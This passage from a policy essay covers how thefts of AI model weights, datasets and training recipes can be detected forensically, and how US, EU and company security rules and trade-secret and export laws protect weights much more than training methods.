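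Alibaba lets people download and modify Qwen2.5-14B, so even if HonestAGI was right, nobody had stolen a secret. The case was also easier to investigate than most thefts would be, because both companies had published their weights. If Huawei had offered Pangu only as a paid service, HonestAGI could not have made this comparison.

### What a finished model reveals about methods

Lineage tests are designed to exclude the similarities that stolen methods would produce. *Stemma* (2026), for instance, counts two models as unrelated even if their architecture, training and performance are similar. Someone looking for stolen methods therefore has to rely on less direct clues.

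The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is one clue to the data mix. Developers usually build it by repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, so the order of the joins reflects what was in the sample. Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used that order in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) to estimate that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the data behind GPT-3.5's was code. But a developer may build its tokenizer from different data than it trains the model on, or reuse someone else's tokenizer. Estimates this broad could not show that a rival had copied the K2 team's seven percentages.

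A membership test checks whether a model was trained on particular texts. In a version that Kuditipudi and colleagues describe, the developer tests whether the suspect model does better on the developer's training examples than on similar examples the developer kept private. A positive result for public web pages would prove nothing, since every developer uses them, but it would be much stronger evidence if the dataset were private, such as examples written by paid experts.

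Rare material makes the best evidence of copying. In 2024 a user accused the makers of a small model called Llama3-V of copying a Chinese model, MiniCPM. Zhang and Goldstein recount that the evidence included questions about ancient inscriptions carved on bone, which few models could be expected to read. A developer can create similar evidence by hiding random strings in its datasets. A model that had never seen a secret string of 40 random ones and zeros would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing it. However, a thief who cleans the data carefully may remove the string, and a model may not memorise something it saw only once.

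A shared training pipeline may leave a faint trace in the weights too. Chen and colleagues measured how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer, and found that this pattern was more alike among different-sized models in the same series than among models from different developers. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which share a developer but differ in data and architecture, fell in between. A thief who copied an entire pipeline might therefore produce a model whose weights somewhat resemble the victim's. The researchers did not test this, and a rival could produce some of the same resemblance by following published designs.

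Some signs of how a model was post-trained can be found only by comparing it with the original model. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with three published algorithms, each algorithm changed different parts of the weights. These differences might help an examiner identify the type of algorithm, but a secret is more likely to be in the reward code or the choice of tasks.

Distillation is hard to prove from the finished model alone. Zhu and colleagues count a student model and its teacher as independent if they started from different random weights, and *modelDNA* (2026) notes that distillation remains an open problem for methods that reconstruct model family trees. A thief could exploit this by using stolen weights only to generate training text for a new model.

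The student's answers may still resemble the teacher's. Bruckner cites a classifier that identified which of five models had written a response 97% of the time, so models do have recognisable styles. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned copy. A developer can also pick up a competitor's phrases by accident, because the web contains a lot of text written by chatbots. Server logs like Anthropic's are therefore better evidence than similar answers.

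### Why a shared recipe rarely proves copying

Even if an investigator learns that a rival uses the victim's secret technique, the rival can say that its own researchers discovered it. Independent discovery is a defence in American trade-secret law, and it is plausible because AI developers read the same papers, face the same problems and test many of the same ideas. For example, DeepSeek published the main algorithm behind R1 before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model.

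A match is stronger evidence of theft when it is less likely to occur without one. Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance that a rival stole the recipe at 5%, and a thief would certainly use the matching technique. If 40% of honest competitors would have found the technique by then, the match raises that chance only to about 12%. If the match is instead an arbitrary detail that one honest competitor in 10,000 would share, the chance rises above 99%.

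The best evidence of copying therefore comes from details that have no practical benefit. Two teams may both choose a learning rate of 0.0003 because it works, but they are unlikely to choose 0.00031847 independently. Copied code can contain the same spelling mistakes, unused functions and bugs as the original. A developer can also plant harmless false details in its documents, as mapmakers have long done with invented streets. A planted detail has to be convincing enough that a thief would keep it, but odd enough that nobody else would choose it.

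Most of these details never appear in the finished model. The victim needs the rival's code, settings or internal messages to find them, and getting those usually requires a court order, a leak or a witness. The proof that CXMT had Samsung's recipe came from photographs on a server, not from an analysis of its chips. A careful thief can also rewrite the code and round off the numbers, which removes the arbitrary details but keeps the useful idea.

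### Models that stay secret

None of these tests works on a model that outsiders cannot reach. An intelligence service could run stolen weights on its own computers for years without giving the victim anything to test. A company could use stolen weights only for internal research, and could also keep a model trained with stolen methods private. The recipients who worry security experts most, such as states and groups that want to misuse the model, also have the least reason to offer public access.

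Tracing is therefore most useful against a commercial rival. It takes a large risk if it sells a lightly modified copy of stolen weights, and a much smaller one if it sells a model it trained with stolen methods. The table compares the evidence each theft would leave.

| Stolen item and its use | Trace | Who could examine it | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, published after some retraining | Hidden units match in order | Anyone with both sets of weights | Very strong |
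| Weights, offered as a service | Better memory of later training texts; response to a planted trigger | The victim, using its own records | Strong, but weaker after long retraining |
| Weights, used only to teach a new model | Similar answers | Anyone who can question the model | Weak |
| Private dataset | Memory of rare or planted text | The victim, by questioning the model | Strong if the text appeared nowhere else |
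| Data mix | Broad shares inferred from the tokenizer | Anyone with the tokenizer | Weak |
| Training recipe | Similar design; possibly a faint pattern in the weights | Anyone with the weights | Weak |
| Recipe with planted false details | The same details in the rival's records | A court, an investigator or an insider | Strong if the details are arbitrary |
| Source code | The same mistakes or copyright notices | Anyone with access to the rival's code | Strong for the code, weak for the weights |
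| Any item used only in secret | Nothing visible outside | People inside the thief's organisation | None without a leak or a search |

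## What laws and company policies protect

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* said that security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights. Government and developer rules for frontier AI mostly support that claim, since nearly all call for protecting weights but few mention training code, recipes or data. Older trade secret laws do cover methods, but they work mainly by punishing thieves after the theft.

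### What the rules name

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights" against transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law lets developers choose the level of security, and it doesn't require them to describe how they secure their training methods.

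The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required safeguards against "unauthorized access to, or misuse of, the frontier models". That wording also concerns the finished model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed to amend it to bring it closer to California's law.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter sets detailed objectives for protecting "unreleased model parameters", including background checks on staff who could access them. The AI Act itself has a broader list in a recital, a passage that explains the law but creates no duties. The recital suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The EU's legislators therefore considered methods, but the code's specific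 objectives are mostly about weights.

Company policies follow a similar pattern, though OpenAI is a partial exception. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, said that tighter security might mean restricting access to "critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights". Companies often revise these policies, so the table dates each wording, and later versions may cover more.

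| Text | Words on what to secure | Are methods covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | "unreleased model weights" | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | "the frontier models" | Not named |
| EU code, safety and security chapter (2025) | "unreleased model parameters" | Not named, though general security measures help |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Attempts at "stealing model weights" | Not named |
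| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "security controls meeting High standard" | Indirectly, through general limits on access |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (first version, 2024) | "the exfiltration of model weights" | Not named |

The omission matters less than it appears from the table, because some measures, such as checking staff devices and removing unused accounts, protect a company's code as well as its weights. Other measures protect only weights. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, but this would not stop someone from sending out a page of settings.

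Even the protection for weights has gaps. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. The EU presumes that models pose systemic risk starting at 10²⁵ operations, so its rules cover more of them. As methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss more of them.

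### When developers must report a theft

A duty to report thefts could help outsiders learn how often they happen, but current duties are narrow. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. That part of the law would not apply if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt.

The RAISE Act, as passed, counted the theft of weights as an incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, and gave developers 72 hours to report the incident. The EU code asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, and expressly counts the loss of the model's weights as such a breach.

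Theft of a training recipe fits none of these definitions well. A breach of a developer's code servers might count under the EU code if someone judged it serious enough, but an employee who described the recipe to a competitor would not have breached any computer system. Stolen methods are already harder to trace than stolen weights, and these reporting rules do little to offset that difficulty.

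### Trade-secret law

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 defines trade secrets to include "methods, techniques, processes, procedures, programs, or codes", whether or not anyone has written them down. Weights probably qualify too, if they meet the conditions of secrecy, protection and value that the lawyers argued over in the Ding case.

The act created two crimes, in sections 1831 and 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code. For both, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied, passed on or received a trade secret without permission. The table shows where they differ.

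| | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one; knowing that it will benefit is enough | Anyone other than the owner |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The defendant intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner |
| Link to trade | No proof needed | The secret relates to a product or service sold or used across state or national borders |
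| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |

The laws' different requirements about who benefits decided much of the Ding case, in which the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Section 1831, the espionage law, is hard to use against someone who steals first and looks for a government customer later.

Victims can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets a federal court award damages, order a defendant to stop using a secret and, in extraordinary cases, seize property without warning. The act does not let the court bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know. Reverse engineering is lawful, so a competitor may study a model it obtained legally and use whatever it learns about the design.

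These laws mostly act after the loss because someone has to discover the theft first. A court can then order the return of files, but it cannot make people forget a technique, and it may have no power over a recipient abroad. The threat of prison deters some thieves, though it probably deters employees who hope to stay in the United States more than it deters foreign intelligence officers.

Prosecutors can act earlier if they charge an attempt. In the OpenAI recorder case, they used a law against intercepting conversations that also covers attempts, so they do not have to prove that the device captured a trade secret. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that someone had installed the device around 28 September, two days before staff found it. If that date is right, finding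 the device limited the possible loss to about two days of meetings, and the law became useful only afterwards.

Trade-secret law also encourages some security, because a company can't claim information as a trade secret in court if it did nothing to protect it. But the standard isn't very demanding, since the jury convicted Ding even though many people at Google could open the files.

### Export controls on weights and technology

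Export controls can apply before a loss, because they require a licence to send certain items abroad. The US rules cover physical goods and also technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, unless an exception applies. A chip designer may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer in its California office can read certain documents.

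US export controls can cover detailed designs for advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's control list mostly omits general methods for training language models, so a company can usually share them abroad without a licence, apart from restrictions on particular countries, recipients and military uses.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set new limits on chip exports and created the first US export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models less capable than the best downloadable ones. It did not cover training methods, so a company could have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a country but not to explain to people there how it had trained the model.

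The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, that it would rescind the framework because of its burdens on American companies and its effect on relations with other countries. The control on weights was therefore never enforced, and there is no evidence about whether it would have worked. A thief would have ignored the licence requirement. The framework's main effect on theft might have come from the security conditions attached to some exports, which would have applied to weights stored in foreign data centres.

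Extending such controls to methods would be difficult. Leading developers employ many foreign researchers, and each might need a licence to read the code they work on. The export rules also exempt published information, so a developer could free a method from control by publishing it.

### Presidential memoranda in 2026

According to Constantin, the prosecution over the OpenAI recorder is tied to a presidential memorandum on American leadership in superintelligence, but he does not describe its contents. Despite that term, the memorandum may not be limited to machines far beyond human ability. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that an order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI.

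The White House's earlier *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, has more definite provisions on theft, though it mainly concerns the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), it is also meant to protect AI from foreign theft and manipulation.

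Its main provision for developers gave several agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage practice attacks, help vet staff and strengthen data centres. The provision names only one threat, "malicious distillation attacks", and does not name weights or training recipes.

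The memorandum still comes closer to covering methods than most of the rules in the table. It defines AI security as protection across the whole "AI technology stack", which includes "data pipelines and labeling systems". Help with vetting staff should also protect methods at least as much as weights, because people can carry methods in their heads. But companies can decline the help, and the memorandum sets no minimum level of security for those that do. It also provides for a classified annex, which could contain more about espionage.

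The same memorandum directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten American interests. Foreign developers therefore have reason to worry about their own methods, including those American companies might find useful.

In the Department of Justice's October announcement of the OpenAI arrest, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". That case concerns conversations, so the government evidently takes some thefts of methods seriously, even though the laws written for AI hardly mention them.

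### The case for starting with weights

The emphasis on weights is practical, because a developer can list every copy of a model's weights, restrict access to those copies and show an auditor that it has done so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that methods generally cannot be "isolated as a single digital artifact". A law requiring developers to secure their methods would first have to define them, and the definition could cover anything from a code repository to a casual remark.

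The two thefts may also call for different kinds of law. AI safety laws aim mainly to prevent catastrophic misuse. A small group can misuse stolen weights immediately but can do little with most pretraining methods. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to keep their methods from competitors, but that reason may not be enough to stop a hostile state from obtaining them, because the public would bear much of the harm.

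Keeping methods secret also has drawbacks, and the first is that researchers publish less. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from published ideas, including the transformer. If a strict secrecy rule had kept the transformer from being published in 2017, it could have slowed everyone, including the companies the rule was meant to protect.

Rules strict enough to contain tacit knowledge would also hurt hiring. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can take their experience to other companies. The rules would have to restrict that freedom, and they might discourage able people from working at the companies that most need them.

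Outsiders would find it harder to check what developers are doing. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report already show the conflict between secrecy and outside oversight. American law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. But employees can report only what they know, and compartmentalization is designed to limit what each employee knows.

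Safety research often depends on the same secrets. To find out why a model deceives its users, a researcher may need to see which behaviour its training rewarded. If the reward code is in a compartment the researcher cannot access, they can only test the finished model and guess at the cause. The public also benefits when competitors copy methods that make models safer.

### How much protection is worth its cost?

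Developers can protect their training methods without strict secrecy. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the two lowest protection levels largely extend what well-run companies already do. A developer can give people access only to the code they need, search the transfer logs of employees who resign and ask suppliers to delete old instructions. It can do all of this and still publish a paper or let an auditor read its reward code.

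In the earlier worked example, a stolen recipe brought a rival 2.4 months closer to the leader. On the same assumptions, if security measures slow the leader's research by 5%, the leader loses about a quarter of a month of frontier progress each year, which is worthwhile if the measures prevent roughly one such theft every ten years. If they slow research by 20%, the leader loses about a month each year, and they have to prevent roughly one theft every two and a half years to be worthwhile.

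This calculation counts only the leader's advantage over one rival. It leaves out the harm to the public from both secrecy and proliferation. It also assumes that the security measures work, but the cheap ones are unlikely to stop a determined insider or a leading state. The recipients best able to use a stolen recipe are therefore also the most likely to get past cheap security.

Basic rules for methods would still close some obvious gaps. SB 53 could require developers to describe how they secure training code, reward code and unpublished experiment logs. A company can list these files, and an auditor can check them. The same description could cover suppliers such as Mercor. If most leading developers already follow the lower levels, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think they might, the rule would require few changes from them and would mainly affect the rest. It would not cover what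 people say or remember, which trade-secret law would still govern.
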